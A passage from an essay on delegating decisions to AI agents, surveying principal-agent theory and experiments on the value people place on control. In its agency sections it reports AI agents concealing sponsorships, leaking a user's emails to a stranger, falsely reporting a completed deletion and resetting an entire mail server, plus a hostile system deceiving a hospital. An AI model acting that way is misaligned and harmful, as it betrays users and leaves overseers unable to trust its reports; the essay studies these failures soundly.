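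An AI agent that can watch markets all night has a similar advantage. But giving an agent more abilities can also do harm, since one that can borrow against the account can lose more than the saver could have lost by picking funds.

### How much to tell the agent

An agent needs information to choose well but can also misuse it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this problem with a medical example. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who doesn't is worth −1. If a hospital can't tell which patients need the treatment, its best choice is to treat nobody, which is worth 0.

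The hospital then gives an AI system another fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this. The hospital gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile system could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The hospital can't detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60% is the 40% it expected. It treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient. If these are the only two possibilities, the hospital should use the system only if it is more than 60% confident that the system is loyal.

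Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to restrict how many patients the system can affect. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the system only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the remaining 99%. The system can't report that most of the larger group need treatment without contradicting the hospital's records, so it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. The restriction also makes a loyal system much less useful.

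A system that tries to do as much harm as possible is an extreme case, but the same trade-off arises when an agent misjudges what its user wants or when someone else has influenced it.

### Incomplete instructions and hidden principals

Hadfield and Koh compare the goal that a developer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. Just as a contract with an adviser can't cover every situation, a developer can't specify in advance how a system should weigh every possible outcome. Developers therefore can't be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. The user's instructions leave further gaps. A saver who writes "invest this sensibly" has said nothing about taxes or about needing $4,000 for a new roof in the spring, which a human adviser might know to ask about.

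Companies can influence how an agent fills these gaps. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their interests shape an agent that is supposed to work for the user. Users may believe they alone control the agent, and so have no reason to look for a conflict of interest. Stocker and Lehr suggest that advertising could make the problem worse. When software does the browsing, nobody looks at the advertisements on a website, so companies may spend the money on influencing AI agents instead.

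The effect of a hidden principal can be hard to predict. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) asked five AI models to choose a worker's hours in 4,500 trials. Each option showed the worker's income, unmet needs and fatigue, and an overall score. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models always chose the option with the highest score. They diverged when they also had a conflicting objective. Claude mostly kept to the best option, GLM mostly chose less work, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen made large changes in both directions. So a user who suspects that a platform is interfering may still not know which kind of mistake to guard against.

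The perfect result for faithful delegation probably overstates the models' ability, because they had a score that identified the best option, which real savers seldom provide. When the models had only the underlying facts, their rankings hardly agreed with the score.

### Do personal agents recommend dearer options to richer users?

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested what AI agents do with personal information when nobody tells them to use it against the user. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits, such as being wealthy or in financial trouble. In about 325,000 trials, thirteen AI models recommended options from fixed lists of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans and 200 computer science doctoral programmes. A typical request was "I have a meeting in Chicago," which reveals nothing about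 the user's wealth. Depending on the trial, the agent knew nothing else about the user, could look up a profile, or could read the user's emails.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category that produced reliable results. The table shows, for five of the models, the difference in average price between wealthy users and those in financial trouble when the agent could look up the full profile.

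| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Giving personal information to an agent that otherwise knew nothing about the user raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones, so most of the difference came from higher prices for the wealthy.

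These differences don't show that the agents harmed anyone, because wealthy travellers may prefer a better seat and a good human assistant might suggest one. The evidence of harm is clearer for users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, but with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was only about $20. The models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides cost.

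Priyanshu and colleagues call this behavior "adversarial delegation," but no seller or advertiser had any influence in the test. They suggest that the models may have taken "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with that much money. If so, the cause was an incomplete instruction, not a hidden principal. Setting a maximum price almost eliminated the difference for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the theory of human agents, firmly limiting the agent's choices can work when a request does not.

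Withholding the right information also helped. Blocking access to financial details cut flight price differences from between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. But blocking only employment details increased Claude Opus 4.8's difference for insurance from $284 to $317 a month. Removing the entire profile still left about a third of the original difference in flight prices if the agent could read the user's emails.

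The users were imaginary, and each trial was a single request. The agents only made recommendations, which a real user could have rejected, but a user who lets the agent book the flight might never learn that the list included a ticket for $91.

### Can software owe its user a duty?

American agency law requires people who act for others to put their principal's interests first. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that current AI agents can't meet the law's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

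It is hard to make an AI agent loyal to its user, partly because several companies shape its behavior. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 AI models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. AI agents also can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from a stranger's. One agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner described the request as urgent.

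The duty of disclosure requires an agent to tell the principal what the principal would want to know. But AI agents can be wrong about what they have done. One told a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had removed them from only one of the places it kept them.

The law measures care against what a competent member of a profession would do, and no such standard exists yet for AI agents. Some of their mistakes are unlike those a competent person makes. For example, one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. AI agents also sometimes disobey instructions they should follow and obey ones they should refuse.

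Human agents breach these duties too. The more important difference is that a disloyal human adviser can lose money, clients and sometimes their freedom. Agency law uses the threat of these losses to encourage loyalty, but an AI agent has nothing to lose. The user could sue the companies behind it, though they may struggle to prove which company caused the harm.

Cheong and colleagues make a good case against treating software as a legal agent, but a saver may still do well to delegate to it. An AI agent that chooses well may serve the saver better than an adviser who chooses badly but can be sued, especially when the sum is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more optimistic about the law than Cheong and colleagues, and regards agency law and principal-agent economics as robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

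### Do the economic models apply to AI?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on agency gives no reason to expect more capable agents to be worse for their principals. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that increasingly capable AI systems would pursue easily measured goals until people lost control over the direction of society. Hanson pointed out that economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find that principals' losses are modest. A twelve-year-old king or queen knows less than any royal adviser, but it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with less capable advisers.

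The stocks example supports Hanson. If the agent's bias stays the same, the saver gains when the agent estimates the right share more accurately. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital is an exception, because a hostile system can do more harm when it has more information. More capable agents are therefore better for their principals only if the conflict of interest isn't too severe.

More basically, most agency models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose a saver tells an AI agent to grow an account from $10,000 to $11,000 by December, thinking only of buying and selling funds. The agent discovers that it can borrow against the account and bet everything on one company. A model that omits borrowing can't predict this, and one that includes it usually assumes the saver has already thought of it and can set limits or adjust the agent's pay. The losses in these models are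 modest partly because of that assumption. Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, but no one may be able to stop a child monarch's adviser from seizing the throne.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends the economic approach, even for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, because principal-agent models are designed to study hidden information and conflicting goals. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious about applying models of human behavior to AI agents, partly because there is too little evidence that they have stable preferences. Principal-agent models are most useful when the principal controls the list of options, as when a saver lets an AI agent choose among 20 approved funds. They are much less informative about an agent with a vague goal and access to everything the saver owns.

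## Experiments that put a price on control

To measure the control premium, researchers have to rule out or adjust for other reasons a person might keep a decision, such as overconfidence, distrust of the agent and a dislike of risk. Asking people how well they expect to do helps researchers adjust for overconfidence. Distrust matters less if the agent gains nothing from a bad decision, and risk aversion doesn't affect the choice if both options can pay only the same two amounts.

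### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to bet on quiz answers. Participants previewed logic questions from their own quiz and an anonymous partner's, and estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. They then chose between pairs of $20 bets, one that paid if they later answered a particular question correctly and one that paid if their partner answered a different question correctly.

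Suppose a participant puts their own chance of success at 50% and the partner's at 55%. Betting on themselves costs 5% of $20, or $1 on average. Someone who cares only about money will bet on the partner, however much they dislike risk, because both bets pay either $20 or nothing. An overconfident participant might put their own chance at 60% and bet on themselves, but that bet would follow from their beliefs and wouldn't show a taste for control.

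If participants had wanted only money, they would have bet on themselves half the time with accurate beliefs, and 56.4% of the time given the beliefs they stated. Participants actually bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

The size of the gap depends on what people see when they choose. In the 2012 working paper, participants who had their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, against a predicted 56.3%. The paper's 64.9% figure came from 22 other participants, who saw the questions but never estimated any chances. Owens and colleagues think that visible estimates discourage people from openly choosing the worse bet, and that the smaller gap therefore understates the premium. People who never estimate the chances may also miss cases where the partner's bet is better.

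Participants responded to the cost of control. When their two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, nearly all took the better bet. When the estimates were within 10 points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. The average premium was between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet, depending on how it was calculated, but most people may not have been willing to pay one. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 participants with consistent choices would pay nothing for control, 18 would give up about $3 on average, and six would pay to avoid it.

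People also tend to avoid bets whose odds they are unsure of, and participants knew less about their partner than about themselves. Owens and colleagues therefore told some participants how confident their partner was. They told others this as well as the partner's score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. With the most information, the gap between actual and predicted bets shrank from 4.4 points to 0.4, but the average premium calculated person by person rose. Owens and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to a few people who repeatedly bet against themselves, and conclude that uncertainty about the partner doesn't explain the premium. That conclusion seems too confident, because only 26 people had the most information.

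Overconfidence is also hard to subtract. To reward honest estimates, Owens and colleagues used a standard method in which the computer draws a lottery with a random chance of winning. Participants who have stated a higher chance of answering a question correctly than the lottery's chance of winning are paid if their answer is correct. Otherwise, they play the lottery. Someone who believes their chance is 50% but says 60% would miss a lottery with a 55% chance and bet on their own answer instead. They may accept the lower chance of being paid because they enjoy betting on themselves, so a high stated chance need not reflect overconfidence.

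A taste for control can look like overconfidence. In an earlier version of *Belief elicitation when more than money matters* (2022), Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that concern for control led people to report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true beliefs. At least 68% of what researchers would usually call overconfidence was deliberate overreporting, for control or for other reasons unrelated to money. An experimenter who subtracts all apparent overconfidence therefore also subtracts some of the control premium.

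The quiz bets are not quite delegation, because the partner answers the same question either way and participants choose only whose answer determines their payment.

### Pricing a decision right

Bartling and colleagues had participants delegate a real decision. A principal and an agent could carry out one of two projects, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. Whoever decided chose the project and an "effort" level, and paid for the effort. Effort was a number from 0 to 100 that set the project's percentage chance of success, so it required no skill that anyone could overrate.

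In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points under the principal's preferred project and 190 under the agent's. Failure paid 100 under either. Effort cost 0.01 times its square. A principal who kept the decision and wanted only money would do best with an effort of 60, which cost 36 points. The expected result was then

0.6 × (220 − 36) + 0.4 × (100 − 36) = 136 points.

The agent first chose a project and an effort level. The principal then stated a minimum effort without seeing these choices. If the agent's effort reached the minimum, the agent's decisions took effect and the agent paid for the effort. Otherwise, the principal's own decisions took effect.

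If the agent chose their own preferred project and an effort of 40, the principal would also get 136 points on average (0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100). A principal who cared only about money should therefore have set the minimum effort at 40. One who demanded 60 would refuse an agent who had chosen 50, and lose 9 points on average.

This procedure removes the effect of distrust. A principal who expects lazy agents has no reason to demand more effort, because a lazy agent will fail to reach even a lower minimum. The minimum therefore measures how good an agent has to be, whatever the principal believes about the agents.

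But a principal might demand 60 for reasons other than control, such as their attitude to risk or concern for what the agent earns. To account for these reasons, in the second part of the experiment the principal saw a series of gambles and stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each one, which economists call its certainty equivalent. Bartling and colleagues had built the gambles from the principal's earlier choices but did not reveal this, and the instructions did not mention delegation.

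For the principal who demanded 60, the two gambles from this game would be:

| Gamble | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control lottery | 184 | 64 | 60% | 136 |
| Delegation lottery | 190 | 100 | 60% | 154 |

The principal's choice of 60 as the minimum implied that the two gambles were equally attractive when only the first came with the right to decide. Suppose the principal now values the first at 130 points and the second at 150, with neither carrying that right. The right to decide must have been worth the 20-point difference. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because the same person, with the same dislike of risk, made both judgments. Concern for the agent can't explain it either, because each gamble also included a payoff for another participant.

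The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average, and 83% of them had a positive premium. The difference in expected payoffs was 7.1%, which is a better measure of the expected money people gave up. The 16.7% figure is probably larger because principals also accepted more risk to keep control. In the example, success and failure are 120 points apart in the control lottery and 90 in the delegation lottery.

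Bartling and colleagues also tested whether principals thought they could influence luck. A throw of two dice decided whether a project succeeded, and 91% of principals would pay nothing to throw the dice themselves. The premium on control was also no higher among people who were more averse to losses.

Doubling all payoffs roughly doubled the premium, so over this range it was closer to a percentage of the stake than a fixed sum.

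### Shared interests and the premium

The premium was also higher when the principal and agent had similar interests. In two of the games, both projects paid both players the same amount, so it made no difference which one the agent picked. Principals still paid to keep the decision, and paid more than in the games with the most conflict.

This result is hard to explain on a purely instrumental account, in which people keep decisions only to get better outcomes. Control is most useful when the agent would choose something the principal doesn't want, but the delegation lottery already includes the loss from that choice, so on this account there should be no premium at any level of conflict. If the method had missed some suspicion of agents, the premium should have been largest where the principal's and agent's interests conflicted most, but it was smallest there.

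The result doesn't fit a desire for power very well either, since some political scientists think power requires a conflict of interest. Bartling and colleagues had expected conflict to raise the premium. They later suggested that people enjoy a decision more when it also benefits someone else, but they can't test this explanation with their data.

The payoffs may explain part of the pattern. In the two low-stakes games with the most conflict, a principal who kept the decision and wanted only money could expect an average of 126 points, compared with 164 in the low-stakes game with no conflict. Because the premium grows with the stakes, it would tend to be higher in the no-conflict game anyway. But even if the payoffs explained the whole difference, the premium would be unrelated to conflict, which is not what suspicion of the agent would predict.

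An adviser's loyalty may therefore not be enough to overcome the saver's reluctance. In the stocks example, delegation was more profitable when the adviser's bias was small. If the saver also values control more when the adviser wants the same thing, the saver will turn down some of the most useful advisers for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### Choosing between random shapes

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked participants to pick the "better" of two colored shapes. There was no rule to discover, and participants were right half the time. After 120 practice rounds, they could either choose for themselves or delegate to an "artificial advisor", a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. The analysis covered 50 people.

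Suppose a correct choice wins £10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. The algorithm is right 90% of the time and charges £2, which the participant pays only if it is right. Delegating is worth

0.9 × (£10 − £2) = £7.20

on average, compared with £5 for choosing personally. A participant who keeps the decision gives up £2.20.

In other rounds, a correct choice won nothing and an incorrect one lost £10. The same algorithm would cost the participant £2.80 on average, with £1.80 in fees and £1 in losses. Choosing personally would cost £5 on average, so delegating would again leave the participant £2.20 better off.

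Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed the offers so that delegating was better half the time. Participants delegated in only about 29% of rounds.

| | Rounds with gains | Rounds with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated overall | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Kept the decision when delegating was better | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Delegated when keeping the decision was better | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The paper's example subtracts the whole fee, even though participants owed it only when the algorithm was right. If the analysis did the same, it underestimated the value of some algorithms, and delegating was better in slightly more than half of the rounds.

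The similar results for gains and losses are evidence against one version of the responsibility explanation. If people delegate to avoid regret, they should delegate more often when they might lose money. These participants didn't, though no one was there to blame them for losses, and they weren't told whether they had chosen correctly.

Participants were slightly overconfident, estimating at the end that they had been right 56.7% of the time. Adjusting for each person's estimate lowered the share of missed opportunities to delegate, but only to 44% for gains and 42% for losses. Participants were as likely to delegate as not when an algorithm was worth about £2.50 more than their own choice in rounds with gains, and £3.53 more in rounds with losses.

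These are very large premiums for a choice worth £5, and the adjustment for overconfidence may be incomplete. Participants could see the shapes before they decided whether to delegate. A person who expects to be right 57% of the time overall might feel 80% sure about a particular pair and keep that decision. One estimate at the end of the experiment doesn't capture these differences in confidence. Some people may also have disliked relying on an algorithm, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

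Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. But a person can know they chose correctly in 70% of rounds without knowing that most of their mistakes came from delegating too little.

### What people are paying for

A principal may want power over someone else, freedom from someone else's decisions, or the chance to carry out their own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing the agent in Bartling and colleagues' experiment. They analysed data from 274 principals in France and Japan.

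Some principals faced a human agent and others a bot that chose its effort at random. Principals who faced only a bot had nobody to have power over or be independent of, which left a motive that Ferreira and colleagues called self-reliance. In a third version, the bot made the decisions but a person who did nothing received the agent's payoff, which added the possibility of power over another person. Having a human agent make the decisions then added the motive of independence.

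| Motive | Comparison | France, points | Japan, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Premium with only a bot | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | Added by a passive person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | Added when a person decides instead of the bot | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance had a clearly positive effect. The negative figures for Japan are weak evidence that the other two motives reduced the premium there.

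However, self-reliance here means whatever premium remains once other people are removed from the game. If principals set the minimum effort too high because the game confused them, the resulting premium would also count as self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the task is abstract and demanding.

An experiment with teams gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) used the same method with 210 participants, some of whom acted as principals in pairs and discussed their decisions in an online chat. The individuals' results closely matched those from Zurich, and teams had about the same average premium as individuals.

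But the premium varied greatly between teams. Pairs that communicated well and agreed easily had a low premium, often too small to distinguish from zero. Pairs that communicated less and were unhappy with how they reached decisions had a premium about twice that of individuals.

A good discussion may have helped people notice that they were demanding too much from the agent, which would mean that some of the individuals' premium was a mistake. But Buffat and colleagues classified teams by how their discussions had gone rather than assigning good discussions at random. People who care less about control may also be easier to agree with, and so more likely to have good discussions.

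### People who pay not to choose

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) developed a simpler test and ran it online with 1,422 people. They first looked for two gambles that each participant liked equally. One gamble stayed the same throughout, with a 75% chance of paying 1,600 points and a 25% chance of paying 600. The other had equal chances of paying 600 points or a larger prize, and the researchers adjusted that prize over ten choices until the participant had no preference.

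Participants then said whether they would pay to choose between the two gambles themselves or let another participant choose for them. Someone who likes both gambles equally can't lose from the other person's choice, so any payment must reflect how they feel about choosing itself. The people who kept the choice picked each gamble about half the time, as expected if they had no preference.

The average participant would pay 67 points to choose, or 5% of the gamble's expected value. But people differed in both directions:

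| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The average therefore describes few people well. The median payment was 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value. A company that charged customers for more control would please some and annoy others, even if they all trusted it completely.

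Freundt and colleagues suggest that their average is lower than in the earlier experiments because their method leaves less room for other motives. Participants' answers to established psychological questionnaires about control and autonomy did not predict how much they would pay for control.

When a separate group could delegate to a coin toss, the average payment fell to 33 points. This suggests that people partly dislike having another person choose for them, a motive Ferreira and colleagues didn't find. The payments may also reflect attitudes to randomness, since letting someone else choose in effect randomises between the gambles, and some people like or dislike randomness for its own sake. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment can't fully separate these attitudes from a preference about choosing.

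### The limits of small stakes

The average payment in Freundt and colleagues' experiment, 67 points, was worth less than seven pence. In a laboratory version with higher stakes, the average was 43 points and the median was zero, though the two averages did not differ significantly. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, a successful project paid the principal roughly 8 to 17 Swiss francs before the cost of effort when stakes were low, and twice as much when they were high. The premium on control grew over that range, but this doesn't establish that it would keep growing up to stakes as large as a person's savings.

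It is also unclear how to apply a percentage from the laboratory to an investment. The saver with $10,000 expects to earn $400 alone or $450 through an adviser. A premium of 7% of the expected gain would be $28, so the saver should still delegate. A premium of 7% of the expected account balance would be $728, so the saver should refuse. The experiments can't show which calculation is right, because participants' payoffs included nothing equivalent to the saver's existing $10,000.

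Delegating would have saved participants little time, because decisions in the laboratory were quick and they had to stay for the session anyway. A saver who delegates gains free evenings. A person might pay to choose between two gambles once and still be glad to hand over the hundredth decision about a pension. In the main tasks, participants also didn't see their results between decisions, so they had little chance to learn how much keeping control was costing them.

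Finally, the losses in the shapes experiment came out of money the researchers provided. People risking their own savings might be more determined to keep the decision or more anxious to hand it over, and bets of a few pounds are poor evidence of which is more likely.

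## Experiments that compare human and software agents

A saver who refuses to let an AI agent choose investment funds may distrust software or dislike handing the decision to anyone. The 2017 experiment with random shapes can't separate these reasons, because participants could delegate only to an algorithm. To find out whether people resist software in particular, researchers have to compare how often people delegate the same decision to a human agent and to a software agent that performs equally well.

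Suppose 40% of savers would delegate to an AI agent that invests better than they do. If 60% would delegate to a human adviser with the same record, some savers object to software. If only 30% would, savers as a group prefer software to people, even though most of them would turn it down.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after finding that people avoided a statistical forecasting model once they had seen it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person. In 2018 they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* summarises research with the same result, in which the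 size of the adjustment allowed made no difference. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) link appreciation to not having seen the algorithm make mistakes. They also argue that the best-known aversion studies showed people rejecting algorithms under particular conditions, such as after an error, and often claimed only that. Logg and colleagues' participants were also taking advice rather than delegating decisions.

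The definition of algorithm aversion covers preferring either one's own judgment or another person's to an algorithm's. These two comparisons need separating, because a person who trusts their own forecast over a model's might reject a colleague's forecast just as quickly.

### The same decision offered to a person and to software

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, directly compared delegation to human and AI agents in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and the other on forecasting. Each participant stated separately how willing they were to delegate to each type of agent, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group happening to be more trusting than another.

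Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. This preference is more surprising in the hiring task, because one might expect people to dislike using software to judge people.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions. The evidence is stronger for the first part of this conclusion. If participants had disliked software itself, they should have preferred the human agent, but they did not. Their reluctance to use either agent could reflect a wish for control, but overconfidence about particular decisions would also produce it.

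Lack of information also contributes to people's reluctance to delegate. In *Measuring preferences for algorithms* (2024), the same researchers varied how much participants stood to gain or lose by ceding control to an algorithm, which measures how strong their reluctance is. For some of these amounts, participants were more willing to rely on the algorithm when they had information about its performance, which shouldn't happen if their reluctance were purely a desire for control.

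In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2022, *Rise of the machines*) found that people preferred delegating to AI over delegating to a human, especially when the decision involved losses. They connect this preference with social risk, the risk of depending on another person. A human adviser who loses a client's money may have been careless or selfish, and being let down can hurt in addition to the loss. Software can also lose the client's money, but if it has no interests of its own, the loss doesn't involve betrayal.

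In the third study, showing participants how the agent reached its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This fits the explanation that people are more suspicious of human agents' motives, since seeing how an agent decides is most reassuring to someone with that suspicion. The result could also occur if participants already trusted the AI as much as they were going to.

The gap may be wider for losses because people delegate more to software when they might lose money, or because they delegate less to other people. The shapes experiment weakly supports the second explanation, because its participants delegated to an algorithm about equally often for gains and losses.

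Delegating to software may again carry social risk when the company that supplies it has its own interests, so laboratory experiments whose agents have no commercial owner test AI under favourable conditions.

Freundt and colleagues' comparison with a coin toss also suggests that removing the other person can make delegation easier. Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), a study with 5,639 participants, found the preference for AI in a moral decision too.

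People sometimes choose to delegate to software even when they could decide for themselves. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, by the Swiss economics institute TWI, summarises an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to infer from their earlier choices what they would have picked, even though it should have been closer to what each person wanted. Dissatisfaction with its choices wasn't the main reason for avoiding it. People may find it easier to delegate a decision when they can state the agent's rule in one sentence. After a lottery paid nothing, participants became more likely to drop the algorithm that imitated them, but not the one that maximised the average payoff.

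### Giving up control for a better result

Schaap and Bosse asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert, and varied what each offered. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income. Each agent promised a profit of 3% or 21%, and either invested the money automatically or waited for the participant's approval.

Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). In a second experiment, 210 people received £1 to invest, and in a third, 210 people were asked to imagine a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. The table shows how far each improvement in the algorithm's offer moved the average answer towards the algorithm.

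| Experiment | Better results from the algorithm | Final say over the algorithm's choice | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | +2.40 | +0.50 | 3.75 |
| Investing £1 | +2.04 | No significant effect | 4.09 |
| Dating, imagined | +1.30 | +1.70 | 3.50 |

In both investing experiments, the average was close to the midpoint of 4, so neither agent had a clear advantage. In dating, the human expert had a slight advantage. Improving the expert's offer had similar effects in the opposite direction, so participants seem to have cared more about what an agent offered than about whether it was human.

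The weak effect of control in investing is consistent with the experiments that found a control premium. On a $10,000 account, the difference between 3% and 21% is $1,800, and few people would give up that much to approve an investment. Control might have mattered more if the promised returns had been 5% and 6%. The second experiment also gave people little to control. A participant with the final say could press a button to buy or abort, and aborting returned the £1.

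Everyone in these experiments had to use an agent, so the results can show which agent people prefer and on what terms, but not how many would have refused both. The dating result suggests that how much people will give up to keep control depends on the kind of decision. A profit of 21% is good for anyone, but a person may doubt that "95% accurate" describes a match they would like, and want to see the match before agreeing.

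### What an override changes

An override lets a person use an agent and still reject its choices. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, compared delegation with an override to full delegation in a market game with 300 participants. Pairs of participants ran competing firms that sold the same product to 60 computerised customers. Customers bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, they split the customers and earned 120 each per round. If one charged 3 and the other 4, the cheaper firm took every customer and earned 180, while its rival earned nothing.

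The software was a pricing algorithm that had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in simulations. It charged 4 as long as both firms did. If the rival undercut it, it charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. Participants practised against it, saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment, and then played five games. At the start of each game, a third of the participants could let the algorithm set all their prices for that game, and another third could sign up for its recommendations, which they could override. The rest had no algorithm.

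On average, 53% of participants let the algorithm set their prices when that was the only way to use it, while 82% signed up for recommendations, which they could ignore. When the algorithm recommended charging 4, participants followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. If the 82% followed all recommendations at those rates, the algorithm determined roughly 41% to 65% of all prices, compared with 53% under full delegation. The option to override the algorithm attracted more users, but it may not have given the algorithm more influence.

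The table shows what participants earned per round, on average, when full delegation was available.

| | Rival delegated | Rival set prices personally |
|---|---|---|
| Participant delegated | 120 | 57 |
| Participant set prices personally | 95 | 50 |

Delegating paid better on average whatever the rival did, yet the share of participants who delegated fell by about five percentage points from each game to the next. Their rivals' behavior helps explain this. In 35% of the markets where only one firm had delegated, the other firm undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. This strategy earns 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but it leaves the firm that delegated with only 15. Normann and colleagues think these participants were willing to earn less to beat their rival.

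People who stopped delegating after meeting such a rival had learned that a predictable agent is easy to attack. They could fear that harm without disliking algorithms. In the first game, 59% of participants who delegated against a human rival earned less than the average participant in a market where neither firm had delegated. Participants also chose whether to delegate, so the averages in the table compare different people, and those who refused may have been more competitive to begin with.

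Overriding the algorithm reduced the firms' earnings. Two firms that had both delegated earned 120 each, while two that both received recommendations earned 69. After one firm had undercut the other, the quickest way back to a price of 4 was for both to charge 1, but participants often refused to go that low. Customers benefited, since the average market price in the last game was 2.2 with recommendations, compared with 2.7 with full delegation and 3.1 without an algorithm.

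Normann and colleagues see these overrides as a possible form of algorithm aversion, in which people accept the algorithm in general but reject particular suggestions. They cite a 2017 forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which a single visible error significantly reduced reliance on an algorithm's advice but a similar error by a human had little effect. But the pricing experiment had no human adviser, and participants might have been just as unwilling to charge 1 if a colleague had recommended it.

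#### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three degrees of control in a bargaining game. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also act without help on any turn.

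The table compares what players said afterwards with what they had done. The last column shows how much each group's total gains differed from those of groups without AI, as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Share of offers made with it | Change in group gains, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 |
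| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 |

In the survey, players preferred the adviser to the delegate by more than two to one, and another 21% wanted no AI at all. But when the delegate was available, they used it for nearly half of their offers, only about six percentage points less than the adviser. The survey answers alone would have greatly exaggerated their reluctance to delegate. However, delegating a single offer is a small commitment, and players could take back control on the next turn.

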